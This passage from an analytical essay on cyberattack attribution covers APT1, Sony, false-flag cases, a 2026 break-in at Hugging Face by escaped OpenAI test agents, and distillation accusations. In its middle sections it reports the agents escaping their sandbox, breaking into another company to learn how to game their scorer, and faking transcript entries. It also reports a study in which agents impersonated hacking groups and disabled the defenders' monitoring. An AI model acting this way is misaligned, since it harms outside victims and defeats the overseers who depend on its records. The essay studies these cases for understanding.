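Now suppose that B and C could have imitated A's malware, so that the investigators would expect the trace with probability 0.4 if either of them did it. The malware matches A's work as closely as before, but the probability that A did it is now only 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.12 + 0.08) = 0.60. If B and C were as likely as A to leave the trace, finding it would not change the probabilities, and A would stay at 0.5.

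The investigators may also be able to guess the imitator more easily than they assumed. If C is keen to have A blamed, they might expect C to leave the trace with probability 0.8, while keeping their estimate for B at 0.1. Finding the trace, which seems to implicate A, then raises A's probability only to about 0.61 and raises C's from 0.20 to about 0.33.

More evidence helps only if it is independent. In the original version, a second trace of the same strength would raise A's probability from 0.86 to about 0.97. But if both traces come from a single file that an impostor could have copied whole, the second adds almost nothing. The calculation also works only if the culprit is on the list. The three starting probabilities add up to 1, so no trace, however strong, can lead the investigators to a fourth party they haven't thought of.

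### APT1 and Sony

In February 2013 the US security company Mandiant accused a Chinese army unit of spying on companies. Mandiant's *APT1* traced break-ins at 141 organisations since 2006 to one group, which it called APT1 (for "advanced persistent threat"). It concluded that the group was Unit 61398, which had its main building in the Pudong area of Shanghai and was part of the army department responsible for intercepting communications.

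Much of the evidence came from watching the group log in to its attack servers, which Mandiant saw happen 1,905 times over two years. In more than 97 per cent of those sessions, the group used Shanghai IP addresses and computers set to Simplified Chinese. Someone trying to frame China could easily have changed a keyboard setting, but would have found it far more difficult to use hundreds of Shanghai addresses for years.

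The members were also careless. One used the name UglyGorilla and signed it in the code of a program written in 2007. In 2004, UglyGorilla had asked on a Chinese military forum whether China had "cyber troops", and an email address that appeared on the forum was used later that year to register an attack domain. In 2011, Anonymous published the user list of a hacking website, which showed the same email address with an internet address in a Shanghai range that APT1 used. An upload to a site for software developers gave the name Wang Dong.

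Critics mostly accepted that the attacks came from Shanghai. The Internet Governance Project was convinced that they came from the city's Pudong district, and thought that the group could hardly operate without at least tacit government approval, but was not convinced that the group was Unit 61398. Thinkst (2013), a security company, asked whether anything other than a registration record connected the internet addresses to the unit's building. It also complained that people with private information were calling the report sound, while people without that information could not follow the reasoning.

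Jeffrey Carr, who ran another security company, objected to Mandiant's method in *Mandiant APT1 Report Has Critical Analytic Flaws*. He wanted Mandiant to list all the plausible culprits and try to rule them out, concentrating on evidence that fitted some of them better than others. In the terms of the worked example, Mandiant had shown that the trace was likely if Unit 61398 did it, but not that it was unlikely if somebody else did. Mandiant had considered one alternative, a secret organisation of mainland Chinese speakers doing the same work just outside the unit's gates, and dismissed it as unlikely. According to VOA, Carr also doubted that state hackers would let anyone trace their addresses. That argument now looks weak, because UglyGorilla's record shows how careless they could be.

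In May 2014, fifteen months after the report, the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* announced charges against five officers of Unit 61398, including Wang Dong. The indictment also used the handle UglyGorilla, according to West Hawaii Today's *Chinese military unit charged with cyber-espionage against US firms*. China called the charges "purely ungrounded and absurd". An indictment is an accusation, and this one contained less forensic detail than Mandiant's report, which was available to the prosecutors.

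The Snowden files are better corroboration. The Council on Foreign Relations' *PLA Unit 61398* lists Byzantine Candor as another name for APT1. If that is right, the files show that the US government had been inside the group's networks and did not need Mandiant to identify it. The public never saw what the NSA found there about the group's identity, so most outsiders still have to rely partly on trust when they link the activity in Pudong to Unit 61398.

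The Sony case followed a similar course, except that the government spoke first. In November 2014 intruders calling themselves the Guardians of Peace stole data from Sony Pictures, disabled thousands of its computers and threatened cinemas showing its films. About a month later the FBI blamed the North Korean government, which had apparently objected to a comedy about its leader, Kim Jong Un.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Update in Sony Investigation* gave three reasons for attributing the Sony attack to North Korea. The malware resembled programs that the FBI knew North Koreans had written. IP addresses written into the malware had communicated with known North Korean ones. The tools also resembled those used against South Korean banks and broadcasters in March 2013. The FBI said it was withholding other evidence to protect its sources.

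These three reasons were not fully independent, because they all assumed that the FBI had attributed earlier attacks correctly. If someone else had attacked the South Korean banks, the similarity to that attack would have been mistaken for evidence against North Korea. Two of the reasons also relied on similarities in software, which an impostor could have copied. Fortune (2015) reported an "undercurrent of skepticism" among security specialists.

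In January 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, answered the sceptics with a new kind of evidence. *Further Evidence Pointing to North Korea as Sony Hacker* (Schneier, 2015) reports that the attackers usually hid behind intermediate servers but several times failed to, exposing addresses linked to North Korea. Comey had "very high confidence" that North Korea was responsible.

Prosecutors first made public charges against a named person, Park Jin Hyok, in September 2018, nearly four years after the Sony attack. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* describes the complaint, which covered that attack and several others. According to the IELR Blog, the complaint included email accounts that Park allegedly used and that investigators had connected to the Sony attack. Such accounts are much better evidence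 than a resemblance between two programs, because a forger would have had to create or take over somebody's correspondence.

In both cases, the first attribution has held up, but outsiders had good reason to doubt it at the time because the strongest evidence was either secret or not yet available.

### Three attacks that looked like someone else's

In the spring of 2015, hackers disrupted the broadcasts of the French television network TV5Monde for three hours and took over its social media accounts. A group calling itself the Cyber Caliphate, supposedly allied with Islamic State, claimed responsibility and posted messages supporting it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of TV5 Monde*, this was enough for the French authorities to believe it was a terrorist incident. The claim took the attackers almost no effort, since anyone who controlled the network's accounts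 could have posted the same messages.

Later investigators found links to APT28, a Russian hacking group. France did not publicly blame the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, until April 2025, when the French Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025) called the attack sabotage by a group that the GRU used. Global Voices' *France accuses Russia of cyberattacks on public services, private companies, and media* (2025) reported that France had never before accused Russia on the basis of its own intelligence. The ten-year delay is therefore a poor measure of how long the technical work took, because the connection to APT28 had been public for years. Nobody has publicly explained why Russia would have posed as Islamic State.

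Investigators caught the next deception much faster. In February 2018, malware that became known as Olympic Destroyer paralysed computer systems just before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Analysts soon found that its data-erasing code closely resembled malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group. SecurityWeek reported that Intezer, a company that specialises in recognising reused code, had found links to China, and that other clues pointed to Russia. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018), published within days of the attack, named no culprit and suggested that so many unrelated similarities might themselves be a sign of a false flag.

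Kaspersky then found a misleading clue in Olympic Destroyer's "Rich header", a section often found in programs made with Microsoft's tools that records which tools built them. According to Security Affairs, the header completely matched known Lazarus malware and nothing else in Kaspersky's collection. An automated system that relied on this match would have wrongly named North Korea. Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018) noted that such a mistake by the United States could have led to sanctions or even war.

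But the header indicated out-of-date software, which did not fit the rest of the file. Kaspersky concluded on its research site, Securelist, that someone had deliberately copied the header from Lazarus malware. The passwords differed too, since the North Korean attackers had protected their malware with passwords of more than 30 characters, while Olympic Destroyer used "123".

This took about a month, and it cleared Lazarus but didn't prove who was responsible. Kaspersky had also found signs of APT28, but those could have been planted too, since the program was full of false clues. CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)* records that the UK government attributed the attack to Russia in October 2020, two years and eight months after the ceremony.

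A forger who uses another group's real tools and servers avoids this kind of inconsistency. Turla, a Russian group, used Iranian hackers' tools in this way. In January 2018, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that Turla was using two spying programs called Neuron and Nautilus. After a two-year investigation, the NCSC and the NSA announced in October 2019 that the programs were "very likely Iranian in origin", a judgement quoted in Infoblox's *Turla APT Exploits Iranian APT Tools* (2019). The Iranians very likely did not know that anyone else was using their tools. Symantec identified the Iranian group as APT34, according to CISA's *NSA and NCSC Release Joint Advisory on Turla Group Activity* (2019).

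A victim who examined one of these programs would have found real Iranian malware, and any records of the first connection might also have shown a real Iranian address. Computer Weekly reported that the attacks appeared to be Iranian. The attacks reached organisations in more than 35 countries, according to SC Media.

The agencies noticed the difference by following implants, the programs left on victims' computers, over time. According to the NSA's *Turla Group Exploits Iranian APT To Expand Coverage Of Victims* (2019), in some cases someone installed an implant from an address associated with Iranian hackers, and servers associated with Turla later connected to it. Some victims' computers also had Snake, Turla's own malware. An investigator had to recognise both groups' servers to see the handover, and one who looked only at the first connection would have blamed Iran.

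Even then, no single group was responsible for those intrusions, because Iranian hackers had broken in and Russian hackers had taken over. Turla may also have wanted the access more than the disguise, since taking over another group's victims saves the work of breaking in. The technique resembles the NSA's fourth party collection. The 2019 advisory did not establish who was behind Turla. In July 2026 the French Foreign Ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* (2026) tied Turla's operations against France to Unit 61240 of the FSB, Russia's security service.

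### What misled investigators, and what the cases leave out

An outsider could copy or invent most of the traces that misled people: a claim of responsibility, a piece of published malware, a header. Turla's Iranian tools were harder to acquire and, unlike the others, were genuine, so checking whether the malware was really Iranian would not have revealed the mistake.

Investigators made these corrections by comparing traces that the attacker could not easily control together. Kaspersky compared a header with the rest of the file, and the NSA and the NCSC compared connections made at different times. In the APT1 and Sony cases, investigators used mistakes and old accounts to tie the attacks to people. A developer investigating its own break-in can make comparisons like Kaspersky's if it keeps the files. For the other methods, it will usually need a security company or a government, which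 will need time. A developer that demands an answer within a week is likely to get one based on the most visible traces, which are also the ones a forger would work on first.

The first suspicion was right in two out of five of these cases, but that is not a reliable guide to intrusions in general, because they are famous partly for the deceptions in them. An ordinary break-in that investigators attribute correctly in a week attracts little attention, so false flags are probably overrepresented among well-known cases.

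The opposite bias is harder to correct. The public hears only about false flags that failed. Suppose that 10 of 100 attacks are false flags, and that investigators expose 4 of them and get all the other attacks right. The public record then contains 4 exposed deceptions and 96 apparently sound attributions, 6 of which blame the wrong party. If forgers improve and investigators expose only 1 of the 10, the record contains 99 apparently sound attributions, 9 of which are wrong. An outsider who counted exposed false flags would think attribution had become more reliable.

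An unknown number of further cases remain secret. Rid and Buchanan acknowledge that some of the most significant attribution work is still classified and that their study did not draw on it. Companies also choose which investigations to publish, and they have little reason to publicize those that produced only a guess about who was responsible.

The later attributions are also open to doubt. In all five cases they came from governments, which withheld some of their evidence and were sometimes confirming their own earlier claims. For example, the FBI blamed North Korea for the Sony attack in 2014, and the 2018 charges were based on an FBI agent's affidavit. As far as is publicly known, no defendant in the five cases has contested the evidence in court, and nobody has confessed, unlike the ByteDance intern, who partly did. The later attributions are probably right, since they draw on more sources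 and better evidence than the first ones. But calculating an error rate would also require cases chosen regardless of outcome, and no public list of such cases exists.

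## Intrusions carried out by AI agents

People directed all the intrusions described so far, and investigators could use their working hours, old email accounts and mistakes as clues. An AI agent, a program in which a language model plans and carries out tasks with little supervision, has no working hours or past. But the company that runs the agent may have a written record of nearly everything the agent did. OpenAI eventually said that its own agents were behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, so the case is a rare chance to see how much investigators had worked out before they were told who was responsible.

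### Two halves of one investigation

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had entered part of the company's production systems and obtained some internal datasets and several credentials. The agent system had carried out many thousands of actions over a weekend. It seemed to be built on a framework for security research, but Hugging Face did not know whose it was or which model it used. The company suggested that someone might have bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without restrictions.

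The agents had escaped from one of OpenAI's own tests, which was neither of the possibilities Hugging Face had published. Most of them ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had never released, and OpenAI itself had reduced the safeguards to test what its models could do.

OpenAI didn't suspect itself either. The intrusion ended on 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, its staff contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

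On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in the research network. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws, and saw no connection with Hugging Face. They then found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in someone's account at an outside company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials cancelled, and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in.

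The two companies compared their findings. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the hostname of an OpenAI server and the same account at Organization 1. OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility the next day.

Any one of these three matches would have been weak evidence. Two thieves can hold the same stolen password, anyone could have used the Organization 1 login because someone had left it exposed on the internet, and the hostname might have belonged to another victim. All three matches together are much harder to explain as coincidence. OpenAI could also check its agents' transcripts, which record what each agent did and wrote.

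Each company had about half the evidence. Hugging Face had its platform's logs and some of the agents' logs, which it had recovered from an outside computer the agents had used as a base. It eventually reconstructed about 17,600 actions, according to its timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI knew which models were running and what task they had, but it didn't know that the credentials in its agents' files came from a break-in Hugging Face was already investigating. Forensic work led both companies to the same account. The case was solved because OpenAI then asked a question that exposed its own role, and published the answer.

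Luck helped as well. The alert on 19 July concerned the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI says played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. If the agents had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have had no reason to investigate.

### Warnings that nobody connected

OpenAI had noticed its agents misbehaving long before this. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious scanning inside the research network, and responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

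On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that something had gained administrator control of the server that supplied software packages to the agents. They took the server offline, revoked credentials and reported the flaw to the maker of the server software. The tests resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents found another way to leave each other messages. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance at the time. It concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

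When Hugging Face announced an intrusion by an unidentified agent system, OpenAI was probably the organisation best placed to guess the culprit. Some of its staff knew that agents had escaped their restrictions and that ExploitGym was involved. Yet *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that the company did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. The OpenAI staff who first enquired about the intrusion apparently did not know that the company's own agents were responsible, so their enquiry may have been sincere, but it was not evidence that OpenAI was uninvolved.

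Even with OpenAI's help, Hugging Face had trouble describing who else the intrusion had affected. Its timeline originally said the agents were based in a sandbox on a third-party provider's infrastructure, as quoted in skybrian's forum post *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The provider was Modal, a cloud-computing company. Hugging Face then amended the timeline to clarify that Modal itself had not been hacked and that one of Modal's customers had left a service unsecured, according to Forlini's (2026) *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

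The amended version that Schneier quotes also makes a weaker claim about what the agents took. The earlier version described the contents of five datasets as solutions to cybersecurity tests, while the amended one says only that their names and files "suggest a connection" to such tests. These corrections did not change the identification of OpenAI, but they show that a victim can know who broke in and still be unsure which systems the intruder passed through and what it read.

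### What the agents were after

OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' records over six days at its offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the experimental model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also sells.

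OpenAI (2026) first said that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions, and Hugging Face's timeline gave the same motive. But Wijk and colleagues later found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers. In their reasoning, the agents assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way, although OpenAI's scorer did not read them. They mainly searched Hugging Face for clues about how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

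The earlier mistake was reasonable, because an intruder that opens datasets related to a test could be looking for the answers or for information about how it is marked. Investigators had correctly identified the models and the company, but they still needed the agents' written reasoning to tell these motives apart. They seldom have a comparable record of a human intruder's reasoning.

Some caution is still necessary because OpenAI chose the period the outside investigators would cover, agreed to their seven questions, and could redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and say that, except where their report notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not examine how well OpenAI conducted its own investigation, so the account of the missed alerts relies mainly on what OpenAI said.

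### If OpenAI had stayed silent

If OpenAI had discovered the agents' role, cleaned up its network and told nobody, Hugging Face would still have had the stolen credentials, the outside account, the hostname and the logs from the agents' base. It could also see that the intruder wanted data connected with cybersecurity tests, an odd target for an ordinary thief. A good analyst might have guessed that someone was testing a model on ExploitGym.

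OpenAI would then have been an obvious suspect. Wijk and colleagues found that Hugging Face had rejected some of the agents' requests as automated traffic because they came from an OpenAI server, so Hugging Face's records may have contained OpenAI addresses too. But OpenAI was a customer and had innocent reasons to connect. Other developers could run the same test, and a hostname might come from a company that the intruder had also stolen from. OpenAI's report doesn't say when Hugging Face found the hostname or how it interpreted the hostname before 20 July.

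This evidence would probably have justified pressing OpenAI for an explanation, but not publicly accusing it. Without OpenAI's records, outsiders could not have counted the agents, identified the unreleased model, or reliably determined whether a person had ordered the attack. Law enforcement might have learned more, since Hugging Face had reported the intrusion and US authorities can compel a US company to hand over records.

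Schneier writes that the same act by a Chinese company's model "would be an international crisis". The forensic evidence could be identical, but American investigators would have little chance of obtaining the transcripts. If the company truthfully explained that one of its tests had escaped, the explanation would sound like a cover story.

### Intent when nobody gave the order

Attribution normally identifies the person or organisation that wanted the attack. A group of agents carried out the intrusion at Hugging Face, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted them to break in. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI. The agents' instructions were to use only a specified flaw in an assigned target program.

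But OpenAI chose to run the test with reduced safeguards and with budgets that let some agents work for days. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets are impossible to exploit in the required way. Wijk and colleagues found that an impossible task pushed agents to look widely for ways to cheat. OpenAI was therefore responsible for the operator without being a sponsor in the usual sense.

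The agents' orders came from other agents. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE[big], sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received assignments that originated with it. In their reasoning, the agents also acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical. The transcripts contain something close to intent, if intent means knowingly pursuing a goal. They contain no hostility towards Hugging Face and no instruction from a person to attack it.

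Legal responsibility depends mostly on the intentions of people and companies. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US computer-crime law, and compares the case with the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Robert Morris meant his worm to enter other people's computers, and the appeals court that upheld his conviction required intent to gain access but not intent to do damage. OpenAI says it didn't intend its models to reach anyone else's systems, so its conduct looks more like carelessness, or possibly recklessness, than like what Morris did.

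California's legal approach avoids much of this problem. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and accused it of being a public nuisance. The state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also alleges that OpenAI ignored obvious signs of escape in the preceding weeks, which presumably include some of the alerts described above. The state seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, among other remedies.

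OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed report and commissioned an independent one, and that every major AI developer has identified the same problem. The court has not yet decided whether the state is right.

The suit also alleges that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company refused to give details of all the incidents. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) describes these as escapes from containment, which need not mean that the agents reached anyone else's computers. But OpenAI has acknowledged that its models used a few outside accounts in other tests. This matters for other investigations because an unexplained login in an organisation's records may come from an AI developer's experiment, and an escaped test can look like a deliberate attack to the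 victim.

### Agents that imitate known groups

Nothing published suggests that the agents at Hugging Face tried to pass for anyone else. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when agents are told to do so. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 instructions based on the public profile of one of five hacking groups (three Russian, one Chinese and North Korea's Lazarus). The profiles came from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of intruders' techniques that many analysts use.

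The agents attacked two simulated networks defended by other AI agents. With five groups, two networks and two defending models, there were 20 experiments. All ten attacks on the company network succeeded, at least in part. The defenders of the military network held out or reached a stalemate in all ten experiments, although one attacker got into two machines after the defender's session had ended.

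For the ten successful attacks, the researchers calculated precision, meaning the share of the techniques they observed that also appear in the imitated group's profile. They reported one figure for each group:

| Imitated group | Techniques observed | Found in the group's profile | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 (Russia) | 41 | 33 | 80% |
| APT28 (Russia) | 45 | 32 | 71% |
| APT41 (China) | 42 | 27 | 64% |
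| APT44 (Russia) | 42 | 25 | 60% |
| Lazarus (North Korea) | 38 | 21 | 55% |

Balassone and colleagues conclude that analysts could plausibly mistake the agents for the real groups and that tradecraft is rapidly becoming an unreliable basis for attribution. If they are right, any state or individual with access to a capable model could run a false-flag operation cheaply.

The experiment does not test that conclusion directly, because the paper describes no analyst who examined the traces without knowing which group the agent was imitating. The model that carried out the attacks also drafted the reports matching its actions to the catalogue, and a human supervisor then checked those reports against the raw logs. In a blind test, experienced analysts would examine a mixture of real and imitated intrusions, attribute each one to a group and state their confidence, and the researchers would count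 the mistakes.

Precision is also weak evidence of identity unless the same techniques fit other groups less well. If 30 of the 33 techniques matching APT29 also appeared in APT28's profile, the traces would fit APT28 almost as well, and a careful analyst would not choose between the two groups on that basis. The paper does not compare each attack with the other four groups' profiles, but it reports that all 20 attacks began with scanning, searching for network services and guessing passwords, which the researchers expected of all five groups. In eight of the ten successful attacks, the agents also took over the defender's monitoring software, a step that appears in none of the profiles.

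Balassone and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, writing that the agents used only 4 to 34 per cent of the documented techniques possible on these networks and that the results bore little resemblance to the assigned profiles. By that account, attribution fails because the traces are "too generic". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that analysts would mistake the traces for the work of particular groups. Generic traces should leave an analyst without a suspect, which is less dangerous than having the wrong one, as would happen with a convincing imitation.

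The agents' intrusions also lacked much of the evidence that investigators use to attribute attacks. None of the agents gained entry through deceptive emails, used custom malware or encrypted its communications with the machines it controlled. A few hours in a simulated network can't reproduce the kinds of traces that tied the APT1 and Sony attacks to people, such as servers reused over years or an operator's old email account.

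Several of the researchers, including the corresponding author, work for Alias Robotics, which develops the agent framework used in the experiment and one of the two defending models. It supplies that model to governments and other defenders. Another researcher works for CYBER RANGES, which provided the simulated networks. The paper declares no competing interests. Companies that sell AI security products benefit if customers think older methods no longer work, but this commercial interest doesn't make the measurements wrong.

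The results do support the more modest conclusion that an agent can reproduce many of a group's published techniques from little more than a public description. Investigators should therefore give such techniques less weight when the rest of the evidence is thin. All the attacks used one model and, in the main experiments, one framework. A preliminary check with a different framework gave similar precision for APT28 and APT29, but nobody has repeated the test for the other three groups.

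### Language models as analysts

Investigators increasingly need AI to read evidence that AI has produced. Hugging Face says that its analysis agents took hours, rather than the usual days, to go through 17,000 events, reconstruct the timeline, extract indicators of compromise and separate real damage from decoys.

Hugging Face's first attempt failed because the safeguards on commercial models blocked requests that contained real attack commands. Those models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Forlini. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. The company advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident.

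Sorting events is easier than judging who caused them. Balassone and colleagues cite one system that extracted techniques from written threat reports with an F1 score of 82 per cent, a measure that penalises both false positives and missed techniques. They also cite tests by Mezzi and colleagues, who found that language models gave inconsistent and overconfident attributions, particularly when they had few labelled examples. Inconsistency is easier to catch than overconfidence because an investigator can give the model the same evidence several times and compare its answers, though this check misses mistakes that the model makes every time.

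More recent models may do better at attribution, but the Hugging Face case is not encouraging. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the records, which produced well over a thousand pages. The analysis agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. They often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying without questioning it, which may have made the attackers look better than they should. Wijk and colleagues think that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, though the investigation could not have been done in six days without AI.

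The investigators in this case analyzed the records with GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that some of the attacking agents ran on. They caught no deliberate deception by the model, but said they weren't confident they would have detected it. An investigator with a choice of models could reduce this risk by giving the same records to a model from a different developer and comparing the answers.

### AI providers' logs as evidence

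A provider that runs a model for customers can record what they asked the model to do, what it did and when. The provider may also have an account name, payment details and the model's written reasoning. In a conventional intrusion, investigators would have to get inside the attacker's own network to see comparable instructions.

Anthropic relied on this advantage in November 2025, when it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It had detected suspicious use of Claude in mid-September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002. According to Anthropic, the group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a small number. AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in for a few important decisions.

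Security researchers complained that they could check very little of this. Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, so other companies could not look for the same intruder in their own records. It also did not publish evidence connecting the accounts to the Chinese state. A customer's prompts can show what the customer wanted stolen, and the targets may suggest a government's interests, but proving sponsorship normally takes other evidence, which Anthropic may have had. Mandiant's critics made a similar complaint in 2013, although Mandiant had published enough evidence for them to argue about.

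The logs may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined contained faked entries, in which the record showed one command but the agent had run another. The agents had been trying to fool the test's scorer, not a human investigator. The researchers found only small, obvious experiments in fakery but could not rule out subtler ones. Many transcripts also had short gaps, and the researchers had to reconstruct the times of individual actions. Copies of the logs that agents cannot reach or alter would be much better evidence.

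The agents also had trouble telling who had written a message, because anyone on the message board could post under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted to accidentally impersonating another, and some agents then began digitally signing their messages. By the end of that day at least 19 had published keys for checking signatures, and the board contained 429 signed messages. Signatures could show that two messages had been signed with the same key, but nothing showed who held that key. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The human investigators could attribute messages more reliably because they could match each message with the transcript of the agent that wrote it.

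Provider logs are no help if the intruder runs an open-weight model on its own hardware. Hugging Face chose this setup for its investigation partly to keep data on its own systems, and it gives an attacker the same privacy. A skilled intruder who knows that providers keep records has good reason to avoid hosted models. Logs are therefore likely to help most when intruders are careless or need a model available only through a provider, or in accidents like OpenAI's, where nobody was trying to hide.

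When an AI agent breaks into a developer's systems, a competitor may hold the evidence. If someone used Claude to break into OpenAI, Anthropic would have the most useful records, and OpenAI would have to reveal its breach to ask for them. Anthropic might be reluctant to search for proof that its product had caused the damage. If the victim suspected the provider itself, it would have to accept whatever records the provider chose to hand over, unless a court order or a legal duty to report incidents compelled disclosure.

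## Tracing mass copying of model outputs to a rival company

When someone distils a model without permission, the developer has its own logs of the requests. But it may not know who the customer is, because a customer who expects to be turned away can buy access through a reseller. It also can't see what the customer does with the answers.

In 2026 American developers, and later the US government, accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a huge scale. The accusations usually combine four claims: that people working for a Chinese developer used the accounts that queried the American model, that the developer directed them, that it trained a particular model on the answers, and that the model is good because of those answers. A provider's records can be good evidence of who used the accounts, but they are much weaker evidence for the other three claims, which concern events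 inside another company.

### How a provider connects the accounts

Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Chinese developers get around this through services that hold large numbers of accounts and resell access. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic bans an account, a new one replaces it. Thousands of accounts that seem to belong to separate small customers may therefore serve a single large one.

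A single request rarely reveals that someone is distilling a model. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning, which any business might send. It becomes suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Anthropic links accounts by looking for identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. US agencies also suggest watching for new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage.

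Those signals can show that one customer is behind many accounts, but not who the customer is. To identify the customer, Anthropic used IP addresses, request metadata and traces of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same users on their own platforms.

Both steps can go wrong. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank SCSP, points out that buying through a reseller doesn't prove that a customer is distilling. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a large business or a team running benchmarks may also send many similar requests.

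Providers may not learn of such mistakes either. The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers without telling them. An innocent customer would get worse answers without knowing it was suspected, so it would have no reason to dispute the suspicion.

### Anthropic's accusations of February 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed each campaign with "high confidence", but it described different evidence for each company.

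| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets | Link to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies | Metadata traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, computer use, vision | Metadata matching public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted a public product roadmap |

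The campaign attributed to DeepSeek was by far the smallest, but it has the most specific link to people. Some of its prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces worked examples for training another model. Others asked for acceptable ways to handle questions about dissidents and party leaders. Those are more useful to a Chinese developer than to most customers, but they are equally useful to DeepSeek's Chinese competitors.

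If Anthropic read the metadata correctly, DeepSeek researchers used the accounts, but whether the company told them to is less clear. One program sending a request every four seconds would reach 150,000 requests in a week, so a single researcher could have done it as a side project. The shared payment methods and synchronised traffic suggest a more organised effort.

Anthropic linked the copying to Moonshot by matching metadata with the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. An impostor could have used the same public details, but is unlikely to have generated millions of exchanges just to get Moonshot accused of breaking Anthropic's terms of service. An honest mistake by Anthropic is more likely than a deliberate frame-up, for example if Moonshot staff used the same reseller as the real distiller. Anthropic doesn't say which details matched, or how many people's profiles they matched.

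MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges. The scale makes a rogue employee implausible, since a program sending one request every four seconds would need about 20 months to send 13 million requests. The published evidence that the customer was MiniMax is less specific than the evidence for the other two companies. A match with a public roadmap would also fit a competitor building a similar product at the same time. The match is stronger evidence because Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training.

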